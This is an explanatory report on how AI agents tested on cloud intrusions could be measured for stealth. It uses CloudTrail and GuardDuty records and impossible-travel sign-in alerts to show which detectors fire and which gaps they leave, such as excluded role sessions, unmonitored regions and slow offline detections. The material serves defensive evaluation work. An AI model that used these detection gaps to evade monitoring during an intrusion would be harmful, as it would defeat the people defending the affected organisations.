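# Cloud audit logs and sign-in alerts as measures of stealth in AI intrusion tests

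## What does stealth mean when an AI agent is tested on a cloud intrusion?

A cloud intrusion is the unauthorised use of an organisation's account at a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. AI agents are language models that operate software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. Governments and AI companies now test whether these agents can carry out intrusions by themselves. They run the tests in a cyber range, a network or cloud environment built for staging and measuring attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks that mimic real systems, in which an agent works alone on a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data.

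Stealth is an agent's ability to reach its objective, the result that counts as success, without a defender noticing in time to stop it. Published results mostly give the share of runs that reached the objective, where a run is one complete attempt by one agent, or how many steps towards it the agent managed. They rarely show whether a defender would have noticed. "Noticing" covers several different events, which can happen hours apart in a cloud account.

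### Valid requests from the wrong hands

An organisation manages its cloud account through the control plane, the set of programming interfaces that create, change, list and delete resources such as virtual machines, databases, storage, users and permissions. An administrator using the provider's website and an automated script both send requests to these interfaces.

The provider has to know who is sending each request. The simplest proof is an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret. The client signs the request with the secret, and the provider checks the signature before it acts. On AWS, an access key works until somebody deactivates or deletes it, so a copy left in a code repository can stay useful for years. A role is safer. It is a set of permissions that belongs to no single person, and a user or program can assume it if the role's own policy allows. Assuming a role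 yields temporary credentials, which on AWS normally expire after an hour, and the activity under them is called a session.

Employees of larger organisations usually sign in to the cloud through an identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, using either a password and a second factor or a passkey. The identity provider then issues a token that the cloud account accepts in exchange for a session. It keeps a sign-in log of these attempts, and the cloud provider keeps an audit log (CloudTrail, on AWS) of the requests that follow, recording who made each request, when, from where and with what result.

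These checks establish that a credential is genuine, but not that the right person is holding it. An intruder with a stolen key sends well-formed, correctly signed requests, and many of them succeed because the key's owner is allowed to make them. Much of the early work is enumeration, which means listing users, permissions and resources to find out what exists and what the key can access. Inventory tools and new engineers do the same thing legitimately. The intrusion may also involve no malicious files for antivirus software to find.

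Cloud intrusions can still involve software flaws, phishing or badly set permissions. In an exercise on its own cloud platform, for instance, AISI had a model find a five-step path from an ordinary user's account to other users' data, for under £150 in model fees. But attackers rely heavily on credentials even when the targets are ordinary machines. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study that set AI attackers against AI defenders, every successful move from one machine to the next relied on credentials.

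This is why the audit log and the sign-in log matter so much as evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that recent US government guidance on incidents with AI agents names four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host and the network) but leaves out identity, the layer of tokens and service accounts through which a deployed agent acts. A security vendor has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning holds up regardless, because the system that receives a request writes its own record of it, and an agent's account of what it did is unverified until somebody compares it with that record.

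### Four things "detected" can mean

When somebody says that a defender detected an intrusion, they may mean any of the following:

1. *Recorded.* A log holds an entry for the activity.
2. *Alerted.* A detector matched that entry, or a pattern of entries, to a rule, or found a departure from the account's normal activity (its baseline), and raised an alert.
3. *Investigated.* A person, or an AI system doing a person's job, read the alert and tried to work out what lay behind it.
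4. *Contained.* Someone or something cut off the intruder's access.

In an invented example, an agent has obtained the access key of a build server, the machine that assembles a company's software. The key allows uploads to one storage area and lets its holder take on a deployment role. At 02:00 the agent uses the key to request a list of every user in the AWS account. AWS denies the request because the key doesn't permit it.

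When an agent's request is denied, CloudTrail still logs the denial, so in the strictest sense the agent has already failed to be stealthy. But the log entry may not trigger an alert. Denials are common. A script that lost some of its permissions last month can produce them every night, and a team that received an alert for each one would soon stop reading alerts. An alert rule may therefore require a certain number of denials within a certain time, in which case a single denial won't trigger it and the run will continue.

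Suppose that the company also keeps a baseline for each key. The build server has never requested a list of users before, so the detector raises an alert at 02:06. The alert sits in a queue until 09:00, when an analyst opens it, sees a build server and a permissions error, assumes that a developer has changed the build script, and closes it. Many people would say the agent was detected at 02:06, even though the analyst didn't discover it.

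If a more suspicious analyst is on duty, the company deactivates the key at 09:15. Any session that the agent opened with the key in the past hour can still keep working until it expires or the company revokes it separately. If the agent reached the protected data at 02:40, deactivating the key does contain the intrusion, but more than six hours too late. The lead time, which runs from the first alert to the agent's objective, was 34 minutes, so the warning was usable, but nobody was awake to act on it.

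Events need not follow this order. Software can revoke a key as soon as an alert fires, without an investigation, but this sometimes cuts off the real build server. An investigation can also begin with a customer's phone call instead of an alert, in which case the investigators have to rely on old log entries.

A claim that a model "evaded detection" means little unless the tester names the stage it evaded, such as recording or containment. Hardly any agent that works through the control plane is stealthy if stealth means leaving no record, but any agent that finishes before defenders respond is stealthy if it only means avoiding containment.

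### What the published tests leave out

A typical test result contains little information about stealth, as AISI's range The Last Ones shows. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 hosts, from reconnaissance to takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. AISI added that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling and did not penalise models for actions that would trigger security alerts. It therefore could not say for certain whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

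AISI kept the same caveat as scores rose quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and that AISI still said its evidence did not show how such capabilities would perform against defended enterprise systems. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* repeated that the ranges had no active defenders, defensive tooling or alert penalties. AISI had recognized this limitation earlier. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) listed the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of capture-the-flag tests, puzzle-like exercises in which an agent looks for a hidden string, and described custom ranges with defensive tooling as part of the institute's approach.

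The lack of a penalty for noise matters as much as the lack of defenders. A run that scans every host and a run that touches six of them earn the same score if both reach the objective, so the test does not reward quiet methods. If AISI ran a detector on the logs from those runs, it would learn how noisy a model is when noise is not penalised, but not how quiet the model could be.

AISI has since tested agents on a partly defended range, Zero Energy, and released the results on 1 December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as an enterprise network that had passed a security design review and had no intentionally planted route to compromise. The agents had to obtain the password hash of an administrator account in the research part of the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra obtained it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs,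 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a router misconfiguration let them start closer to the protected systems than AISI had intended.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy, the hardened range, ran automated endpoint protection, which is software that looks for and blocks malicious activity on individual machines. It had no security operations centre (the team that reads alerts) and no human or AI incident response. It was also entirely on-premises with no cloud identity provider, a setup AISI itself called unusual for a network today. A result from Zero Energy can therefore show that an agent got past some automated defences, but not whether an analyst would have understood an alert or what an identity provider's sign-in log would have contained.

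The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, made the same distinction. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, according to remarks reproduced in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* also reports his warning that attacks of this kind would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. His view that the attacks would be detectable is an informed official's judgement, which the test could not check because the range had no security team.

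Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would need to "avoid or outpace" any detection or active security team. An agent that avoids detection raises no alert, while one that outpaces it raises alerts but still succeeds. A test that records only success does not distinguish these cases, even though the first calls for better detectors and the second for faster human response or automatic containment.

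The Zero Energy runs were long enough that outpacing a defender would probably not have been easy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, and the fastest run that Diario TI mentions took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If an alert had fired in the first minutes, a defender would have had most of that time to act. But the run lengths give only the maximum time a defender could have had. The models spent part of their effort designing experiments and building their own tools, and some of that work may have left no trace on the target. The first alert could just as well have come near the end.

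Unlike Zero Energy, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, includes defenders. Without them, AI attackers succeeded at rates between 41% and 100%, depending on the environment. With AI defenders present, the range fell to between 0% and 55%. In one military scenario, a defender built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fully contained the attack in 48 minutes without losing any of the 15 hosts. In an enterprise scenario, the same model tripled the time the attacker needed. These effects are large, but they measure the attacker's success, which a defender can reduce by closing a hole before the attacker arrives as well as by reading an alert and cutting off a session. The paper calls monitoring infrastructure the critical variable between attacker and defender, which is a reason to measure what the monitoring detected as well as who won.

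Some evidence suggests that models can differ widely in success but little in stealth. The evaluation company Irregular scores evasion as a separate skill, using short isolated tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on these tasks of 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the two models' results on Zero Energy were as far apart as possible. Isolated tasks do not show whether a defender would notice a whole intrusion, and the comparison covers only one pair of models from one developer. Even so, it would be rash to infer a model's stealth from its success rate.

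Stealth matters to AI developers because some of their safety frameworks refer to it when setting thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, collected developers' thresholds in February 2026. Anthropic's mentioned "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions", and Meta's mentioned the automated compromise of a corporate environment protected according to best practice. Without a measure of detection, a developer has to rely on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold like Anthropic's.

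### The cost of putting defenders in

The obvious remedy is to add defenders to the test. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They returned to a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Human participants had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, given little guidance, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Passive targets are almost useless as a measure at that point, and the researchers conclude that relevant tests will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that a test with only an attacker leaves out any help AI gives to the defence.

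They also concede that tests with active defenders are significantly more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The dependence on skill may be the worse problem for comparing models. If one model faces a rested team and another faces a tired one, the difference between their scores is weak evidence about the models themselves.

Recording and alerting are easier to hold constant than investigation and containment. A tester can put the logs of a run through a fixed set of detectors, and later through a better set, without an analyst having to watch the run. But a replayed log cannot show what the agent would have done if someone had revoked its key halfway through, so investigation and containment still need people or an AI system standing in for them. If the alerts are trustworthy, this method would still provide more information than most published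 results do.

Testers need to know whether the alerts that organisations build on cloud audit logs and sign-in logs would catch an agent during its enumeration, while there is still time to act. They also need a way to score the agent's evasion after a run, whether or not the run produced alerts.

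## How do cloud audit logs record an agent's API calls, and what turns them into alerts?

CloudTrail records each request as an event, a short block of text divided into named fields. An alert built on the audit log can use only the information in those fields.

### One record, field by field

AWS's *Incident response guide for AWS CloudTrail investigations* follows an intruder who exploited a flaw in a company's web application. The intruder obtained temporary credentials for a role called webdev, which belonged to the virtual machine hosting the application, and used them to try to create a new user in the account. AWS denied the request. The table shows the main fields of the resulting record, with their meanings taken from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

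| Field | Content in this record | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eventTime | 22 September 2025, 15:53:49 UTC | When AWS completed the request |
| eventSource | iam.amazonaws.com | The service addressed, here the one that manages users and permissions |
| eventName | CreateUser | The action requested |
| userIdentity | A session of the role webdev | Whose credentials signed the request |
| sourceIPAddress | Omitted from the guide's extract, but shown for the sign-in that followed | The internet address the request came from |
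| userAgent | aws-cli/2.17.48, on Windows | The client software |
| errorCode | AccessDenied | Why the request failed; absent if it succeeded |
| readOnly | false | The request would have changed something |

In this record, the userIdentity field also contains the virtual machine's identifier, which let the investigators trace the stolen credentials to one compromised machine. The error message includes the name of the user the intruder tried to create, "adm1n", with the digit 1 in place of the letter i. A broken script would be unlikely to pick that name, though it might well send a request to create a user and be refused.

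No field records whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent the request. If an agent uses Amazon's command-line client, the userAgent field contains that client's name, just as it would if an engineer typed the same command. CloudTrail marks requests that an AWS service makes on a customer's behalf. AWS recommends checking for this mark as more companies run legitimate agents inside its services, but the mark's absence shows only that a person or program used the credentials directly.

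Six minutes after the refusal, the intruder signed in to the AWS website under the same role, without a second authentication factor. At 17:20 the intruder used the role to request a list of AI models in another region (AWS divides its services geographically), and less than six minutes later sent a prompt to one of them. Viewed one at a time, most of these records could pass for a developer's, but they share a role and a source address. An alert on the first refusal could have given the defenders up to 92 minutes' warning before the intruder used the model.

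The time stamp in a CloudTrail record comes from the AWS server that handles the request, so the tester does not depend on the clock of the agent's machine. AWS also gives requests identifiers, which it can return with its responses. A tester who keeps the responses can use the identifiers to match the requests in an agent's transcript to their CloudTrail records, then look for requests that the transcript leaves out.

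CloudTrail leaves the response field empty for requests that only read data, so the log can show that an agent asked for a list of users but not which names it received. When the intruder exchanged messages with the AI model, CloudTrail recorded the lengths of the prompt (944 tokens, the units in which models process text) and the reply (126 tokens), but not their text. The text goes only to a separate log that the customer must have switched on beforehand. A tester can fill these gaps from the agent's transcript, which an investigator of a real intrusion usually doesn't have.

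### What the default log contains, and when it arrives

CloudTrail's record types include management events and data events. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, management events are control plane operations and some events that are not API requests, such as a sign-in to the AWS website. Data events are operations on or within a resource. Listing an account's storage areas produces a management event, while opening a file in one of them produces a data event.

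A trail is the setting that delivers CloudTrail's records to a customer's own storage. According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, a trail logs management events by default but not data events. Customers must pay to log data events such as file opens, and a busy application may open millions of files a day.

The default log is better for detecting enumeration than for measuring lead time. It includes requests to list users, roles and virtual machines because these are control-plane activity. But if the agent's objective is a protected file, the log may record the search but not the moment the agent opens the file, which leaves lead time without an end point. To capture that moment, a tester can enable data events for the protected storage or have the cyber range record when the agent reaches the objective.

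Some sensitive reads count as management events. *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, AWS's catalogue of alerts from its threat detection service, includes requests for stored passwords and other secrets among the management events that GuardDuty analyses. Testers can therefore use the default log to measure the end of a run when the range's objective is a password in AWS's secret store, but not when it is a file in ordinary storage.

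AWS currently says that CloudTrail delivers records about five minutes after a request on average, but it does not guarantee this. The *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* for AWS's China service still give the older figure of 15 minutes. Tracebit, a company that sells decoy credentials and resources, says AWS changed the figure in its main documentation in March 2023. Tracebit's own systems process a record within seconds of delivery, so most of its detection time is spent waiting for CloudTrail.

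The records also don't arrive in order, so a detector that counts requests within a certain period has to sort them by eventTime, not by arrival. When AWS delivers a record late or later corrects it, it attaches a note giving the reason, which can be a delivery delay, wrong or missing data or, very rarely, a service outage. A tester should allow for late records before concluding that part of a run left no record.

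Microsoft and Google keep comparable logs for their own clouds. The main difference in their long-standing defaults concerns reads:

| Log | Contents | On by default? | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | Management events, both reads and changes; data events as an option | Management events yes, data events no | 90 days in the built-in history; a trail's files stay until the customer deletes them |
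| Azure activity log | Changes to resources and some other actions, but not ordinary reads | Yes | 90 days |
| Google Cloud Admin Activity log | Changes to the configuration of resources | Yes, and customers cannot disable it | 400 days |
| Google Cloud Data Access log | Reads of configuration, and reads and writes of data | No, for most services | 30 days |

Microsoft and Google may have changed these defaults, and customers can extend most of them, so a tester should check the settings of the account in use. Delivery times on Azure and Google Cloud also depend on how the customer exports the logs, so the tester should measure them on the range itself. If the defaults still apply, the same enumeration produces a detailed record on AWS and a much thinner one on Azure and Google Cloud. An agent may appear stealthy on Azure only because the log omits most of what it does, so its results there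 are weak evidence of how it would fare on AWS.

### One burst of requests under four kinds of detector

Suppose a company runs a monitoring script under its own AWS role. The script makes about 20 requests an hour to two services, one for virtual machines and one for databases. An agent obtains the role's temporary credentials and starts enumerating the account at 14:00. In three minutes it sends 300 requests to fifteen services, and AWS denies 100 of them. The script normally makes about one request in that time. All 300 requests ask AWS to list or describe resources, so CloudTrail logs them as management events. The example is invented but realistic for hurried enumeration.

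**Fixed rules.** A fixed rule fires when a record meets stated conditions, regardless of what is normal for the account. AWS lists several GuardDuty alerts of this kind, called findings. They cover requests from the anonymising network Tor, from internet addresses on a threat list, and from machines running Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. Another fires when somebody uses a virtual machine's temporary credentials from an address outside AWS.

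None of these rules depends on how many requests the agent makes. If the agent works from the script's own virtual machine, uses an ordinary client and only reads, the burst matches none of them. If the agent has moved the credentials to a computer outside AWS, the finding for virtual-machine credentials should fire on the first request, with high severity. The outcome depends on where the agent works, which the tester often decides. Similarly, a tester who equips the agent with Kali Linux may trigger the Kali finding in every run, and those alerts would result from the tester's choice of equipment rather than the agent's carelessness.

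In September 2026, AWS released 35 more fixed rules that GuardDuty customers can choose to add, for activity that is suspicious in some accounts and routine in others (*Amazon GuardDuty adds optional threat detection rules*, 2026). A burst of list requests matches none of AWS's examples, which are sharing a machine image outside the company, disabling network traffic logs and signing in without a second factor.

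A threshold triggers an alert when a count passes a limit within a set time. If the limit is 20 denied requests per identity in five minutes and the agent's 100 denials are evenly spaced, the agent passes it with the twenty-first denial, after 38 seconds. If the limit were 100 requests of any kind in five minutes, the agent would pass it after about a minute. With average delivery, the record of the twenty-first denial would reach the detector at about 14:05:38, more than two and a half minutes after the burst has ended. The alert can still be in time if the agent needs longer than that to get from a list of resources to its objective.

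Published rules use much shorter periods. One rule on detection.fyi, a site that republishes detection rules, looks for multiple read-only discovery requests from a single AWS resource within ten seconds. The burst averages about 17 requests in ten seconds, so it may well trigger the rule, although the rule covers only requests made through the command-line client. The site rates the rule's tendency to raise false alarms as medium.

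CloudTrail has its own statistical counter, Insights, which a customer must enable. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails* lists two types of Insights event, one for an unusual rate of calls and one for an unusual rate of errors. An event typically identifies one API operation as the source of the unusual activity, which suggests that Insights evaluates each operation separately. If so, a burst spread over fifteen services could add only a few requests to each count, and the company might get no Insights event even though its simple limit on denials would easily catch the burst.

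An anomaly model compares new activity with a baseline learned from an account's past. GuardDuty's model considers factors such as who made a request, from where, and which operation they requested. According to AWS's *Finding details*, GuardDuty profiles both the individual identity and the account as a whole, including the client software and network from which requests usually come. GuardDuty classes behaviour as rare if it occurs less than once a month, infrequent if a few times a month, and frequent if daily to weekly.

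The relevant finding for the burst is Discovery:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior, which covers unusual requests to get, describe or list resources. Despite its name, it can apply to a role as well as a user. The monitoring role has never used thirteen of the fifteen services, so the model would probably raise this finding. The novelty of the requests may matter more than their speed, because AWS does not name speed as a factor in this finding, although it does not claim its list of factors is complete. AWS does not state how unusual a request must be, so nobody outside the company can work out the result in advance.

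If the finding appears, it lists the most suspicious request first, followed by other unusual requests that the same identity made at around the same time. It separates successful requests from failed ones and gives the type of error. The company could see from a single finding that the monitoring role had started making requests about services it had never used, and that AWS had refused many of them. But one finding may cover many requests, so the number of findings is a poor measure of how much an agent did.

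The finding's default severity is low. In AWS's catalogue, the anomaly findings for credential access, persistence and privilege escalation are medium, and those for the removal or destruction of data are high. This ranking makes sense for a team with limited time, since an unusual list request is often harmless and an unusual bulk copy of a database often isn't. But it gives the lowest priority to the warnings that could come earliest. If a company wakes an analyst only for high-severity findings, the burst would raise an alert but nobody would be looking at it.

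Assessing the burst also depends on GuardDuty having had time to learn what the monitoring role normally does. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs* states that the service does not examine activity from before a customer enabled it. A cyber range built that morning has no earlier activity, so a GuardDuty model may have no useful baseline to compare an agent's behavior with. It could miss the burst or treat the tester's own setup work as equally unusual.

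For the same reason, a tester cannot save the CloudTrail records from a run and put them through GuardDuty a month later, so GuardDuty has to be on during the run. The tester can replay saved logs against rules they can apply independently, such as a limit on denials, but not against this model.

Repeated runs can also make alert counts harder to interpret. GuardDuty keeps updating its profiles, and AWS states that for the finding about virtual-machine credentials, GuardDuty eventually treats continued activity from the same outside host as expected and stops raising the finding. If a tester attacks the same account from the same host for a month and later runs raise fewer alerts, the agent may have become stealthier, or GuardDuty may have begun to treat its activity as expected. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by giving each run its own account with the same prepared history.

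A **canary** has no legitimate use, so the detector doesn't need a baseline or a count. If the company leaves a decoy access key on the monitoring script's machine and the agent tries it, the first request signed with that key is enough to trigger an alert, even if AWS denies the request. In the burst described, the agent uses only the role's own credentials, so the decoy key doesn't trigger an alert.

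Whether other decoys trigger an alert depends on how far the agent goes. An agent that lists all the storage areas in the account may see a decoy's name without touching the decoy. If it then lists or opens the files inside, CloudTrail treats that as a data event, which it does not log by default. The company has to enable data events for the decoy storage area to get an alert. Even then, the alert cannot arrive before the record, as Tracebit's figures show. Controlled tests could measure how often agents touch decoys in practice.

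So the burst would almost certainly exceed a per-identity limit on denied calls, and would probably set off GuardDuty's anomaly model if the account has enough history. It would set off a fixed rule only for some reason other than its size, and a canary only if the agent touched one. If a tester reports only that an agent "triggered no alerts", a reader cannot tell whether the agent was careful or the range lacked the one detector that would have fired.

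### What a rule leaves out to keep false alarms down

The company could get more alerts by broadening its rules, but broader rules would also flag more legitimate work. The security software company Elastic publishes its detection rules with the reasoning behind them, and one rule shows how much coverage an author may give up to limit false alarms.

Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root* raises an alert when CloudTrail records that an IAM user or the root user has successfully created an agent in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models and agents built on them. An IAM user is a named user with permanent credentials, and the root user has full control of the account. An intruder with access to the account could create a Bedrock agent to keep that access or to send data out. The rule excludes all agents created in role sessions.

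Elastic's rule excludes role sessions because they include automated deployment systems and engineers who sign in through an identity provider. Both may create Bedrock agents as part of their work, in ways that vary widely between customers, so including these sessions would raise false alarms at many companies.

The exclusion is reasonable for a rule that thousands of different companies might install, but it leaves out a lot of activity. The intruder in AWS's investigation guide worked under the webdev role throughout, so the rule would not have fired if that intruder had created a Bedrock agent. AWS encourages customers to use roles and temporary credentials wherever they can, and the rule covers less of a company's activity when the company follows this advice. Elastic describes using a personal key to deploy an agent in production as a misconfiguration worth noting.

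The narrower rule still raises some false alarms. Elastic gives it low severity and warns that developers may trigger it when experimenting under their own user accounts. The rule matches only successful creations, so an agent whose attempt is refused does not trigger it, although CloudTrail records the refusal.

Someone who knows the account can write a better rule. If a company uses a single role to deploy Bedrock agents, it can raise an alert when any other identity, including another role, creates one. Elastic also recommends limiting permission to create agents to specific deployment roles. AWS would then deny requests from everyone else, so the company's rule would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

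GuardDuty's optional rules rest on the same idea, that the owner of an account knows what should not happen in it. According to AWS's *Custom Detection Rules in GuardDuty*, a customer can first try a rule in a dry run, which lasts up to 14 days and counts matches without raising alerts. The customer can then see how often the rule matches ordinary activity before an analyst has to read the alerts. A tester could use the dry run in the same way, by letting the range's simulated employees work for two weeks before the agent arrives. Whoever designs the test environment has to decide how many false alarms it should produce for the results to be meaningful.

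The choice of alert rules affects how stealthy an agent appears. If a tester uses only vendors' generic rules, an agent may raise no alerts in a range where well-tuned rules would have caught it several times. If a tester instead enables every available rule in a range with no legitimate activity, the agent will look conspicuous because nothing else is there to cause false alarms. When testers publish a result, they should list the rules that were enabled and state whether anyone adapted them to the account.

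AWS offers some evidence that better modelling can ease the trade-off. *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (2021) describes eight anomaly findings that AWS added to GuardDuty in March 2021. A post on AWS's security blog reports that, on average, they cut alerts about anomalous account activity by more than half while AWS expanded monitoring coverage by over 300%. These are AWS's own figures, and they measure the number of alerts customers received and the amount of activity GuardDuty examined, not the share of real intrusions it caught.

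### Detectors that differ between accounts and between months

With most detectors, recording comes before alerting, as Section 1 described, but GuardDuty can alert on events that the customer's own log never recorded. It reads a separate stream of events directly from CloudTrail in near real time, and AWS says that this stream can include data events for storage even if the customer has not enabled them in the audit log. GuardDuty analyses the events and then discards them. A company could therefore receive an alert that somebody had copied an unusual number of files and find no list of those files in its log. In a test, the alert would count as a detection, but the tester could not use the customer's log to check what had caused it.

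Because GuardDuty reads this direct stream, the five-minute average for delivery to a customer's storage does not apply to it. AWS gives no figure for GuardDuty's delay, only the phrase "near real time", so a tester who wants to calculate lead time has to record when each finding appears.

GuardDuty works region by region, so coverage can vary within a single company. In the webdev case, the intruder moved to a second region before using the AI model. AWS thinks the move was deliberate, because companies often monitor their regions unequally, and it advises them to have the same detection in every region, including those they don't use. In a test, GuardDuty has to be active in every region the agent can reach. Otherwise, a run may look stealthy because the agent moved, perhaps by accident, into a region without a detector.

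The alerts an agent raises also depend on the date of the test, because AWS changes what GuardDuty detects. AWS's *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty*, which covers the China regions, lists a new finding for access keys that Amazon's threat intelligence has flagged as compromised (March 2026) and a new protection plan for AI services (July 2026). Over the same year, AWS extended its findings on stolen temporary credentials to more kinds of resource. An agent that made the same requests in January and October could therefore raise alerts in October that did not exist in January. The two results would not be comparable as measures of the agent unless the tester had held the detectors constant, which may be impossible with GuardDuty because AWS maintains the service and customers cannot go back to an earlier version.

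## When do impossible-travel and other sign-in alerts fire, and would they fire on an agent?

GuardDuty analyzes what an identity does inside a cloud account. Sign-in detectors, of which impossible travel is the best known, look for signs in the identity provider's records that someone other than the owner is using an account. They can fire only if the identity provider handles some of the intruder's activity, and with some stolen credentials it never does.

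### What an identity provider logs

A record in Microsoft Entra ID's sign-in log identifies the user, the client application, the resource requested and the IP address of the request. Microsoft keeps four such logs, for interactive user sign-ins, non-interactive user sign-ins, service principals and managed identities.

In an interactive sign-in, a person supplies an authentication factor, such as a password, a fingerprint or a reply to a phone prompt. In a non-interactive sign-in, software acts for the user without anyone supplying a factor, typically to refresh a token. When someone signs in, Entra issues a short-lived access token, often with a refresh token that the application can exchange for new access tokens. An employee who signs in at nine may cause a refresh every hour until the evening without noticing. Microsoft groups refreshes that differ only in their time into one row, so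 counting rows will undercount refreshes.

Programs sign in too. A service principal is an application's identity in Entra and authenticates with a certificate or a secret. A managed identity is a program identity whose credentials Azure manages.

Microsoft has also begun to log sign-ins by AI agents that a company registers under their own identities. It says that some of these appear among service principal sign-ins and others among non-interactive user sign-ins. This does little to identify an intruding agent, because an agent that signs in with a stolen password appears in the log as the employee whose password it used.

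A tester should collect all four logs, partly because sign-ins aren't always recorded in the log one would expect. Since April 2025, Microsoft has used the non-interactive log to record new sign-ins that obtain a refresh token with a FIDO2 security key, although a person normally has to touch the key. For server applications that hold their own secret, that log also gives the address to which Entra first issued the token, not the address that sent the refresh request, so the tester can't use that field to work out where an agent was.

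### London to Sydney in two hours

Suppose an employee signs in from London at 09:00, and the same account signs in from Sydney at 11:00 London time. The detector looks up an approximate location for each internet address and calculates the shortest distance between the two over the Earth's surface, about 17,000 km. It then divides by the time:

17,000 km ÷ 2 hours = 8,500 km/h

*Trackly* (2026), which describes an anomaly detector for online services, sets the limit at 1,000 km/h because commercial jets fly at about 800 to 950 km/h. Okta's *About behavior types* gives a default of 805 km/h (500 mph). The Sydney sign-in exceeds both many times over. Okta's lower limit could also flag a real traveller. A passenger who signed in just before a 17,000 km flight at 900 km/h and again on landing would exceed it, though time in airports and a stopover would usually lower the average speed.

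Not every product does this calculation. Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* describes an alert that compares the time between two activities with the expected travel time, but it locates users only by country or region. It doesn't fire when both places are in the same country or in neighbouring countries. Elastic's *Microsoft 365 Portal Logins from Impossible Travel Locations* looks for successful sign-ins from two countries within a short time, without calculating speed. Each time the rule runs, it searches only the previous 15 minutes.

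| Two sign-ins to one account | Implied speed | Okta's default limit | Microsoft's Defender alert | Elastic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, then Sydney two hours later | 8,500 km/h | Exceeded | Can fire | Probably can't fire, because the sign-ins are too far apart in time |
| New York, then Los Angeles two hours later | About 2,000 km/h | Exceeded | Can't fire (same country) | Can't fire (same country) |
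| San Diego, then Tijuana ten minutes later | About 150 km/h | Not exceeded | Can't fire (neighbouring countries) | Can fire |

These outcomes follow from the published descriptions, not from tests. They differ between products in all three cases, so a tester who reports that "impossible travel did not fire" has to name the product.

The Defender alert may also be switched off. To reduce false alarms, Microsoft now classes impossible travel as a "behavior", a record that gives an investigator context but may not be reliable enough for an alert. Microsoft says the affected policies are off by default and send no alerts. A customer who still wants the alert can write a custom rule.

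Entra has a similar detection, atypical travel, which also considers whether either location is unusual for the user. Microsoft calculates it offline, meaning after the sign-in, and says offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports. Both Astra models' median runs on Zero Energy took less than 48 hours, so on a comparable range that used Entra, an agent could trigger a correct alert and finish before any defender could read it.

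### Why honest users set off the alert

IP addresses give only a rough location, and when two sign-ins are close in time, even a small location error produces a high implied speed. If someone signs in twice from the same desk, one minute apart, and the lookup places the sign-ins 20 km from each other, the implied speed is 1,200 km/h. Microsoft's comparison of countries avoids most errors of this size but misses all movement within a country.

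A virtual private network (VPN) causes larger errors because it routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. An employee in London can appear to be in Sydney, at an address shared with hundreds of colleagues. Microsoft's detection is designed to ignore VPNs and locations that other people in the organisation use regularly. Customers can also tag their own address ranges. If both addresses carry a corporate tag, the alert fires only at the highest sensitivity setting, but if only one does, the detection works as normal. Microsoft also suppresses some activity from cloud providers, because the location of a data centre reveals little about where the user is. This could affect agent tests, since a tester may well run the agent on a rented cloud server.

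Phones also cause false alarms. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* describes a phone that is in airplane mode while its owner flies abroad. The records still show it as connected to the office's email service, so when it reconnects at the destination, the owner seems to have travelled there instantly.

*Cry Wolf* (2020) studied how analysts handle alerts, using a set of impossible-travel alerts modelled on real ones from the University of North Carolina Wilmington. The set had 19 true alarms. Its false alarms included 15 in which the user had made the journey in close to the typical time, 12 that involved a server or hosting service, eight from mobile devices and seven from VPNs. The researchers chose these numbers for the experiment, so they are not a false-alarm rate. The hosting cases show why an intruder's agent can be hard to identify, because it can produce the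 same pair of locations as an employee's own software when both run on rented servers.

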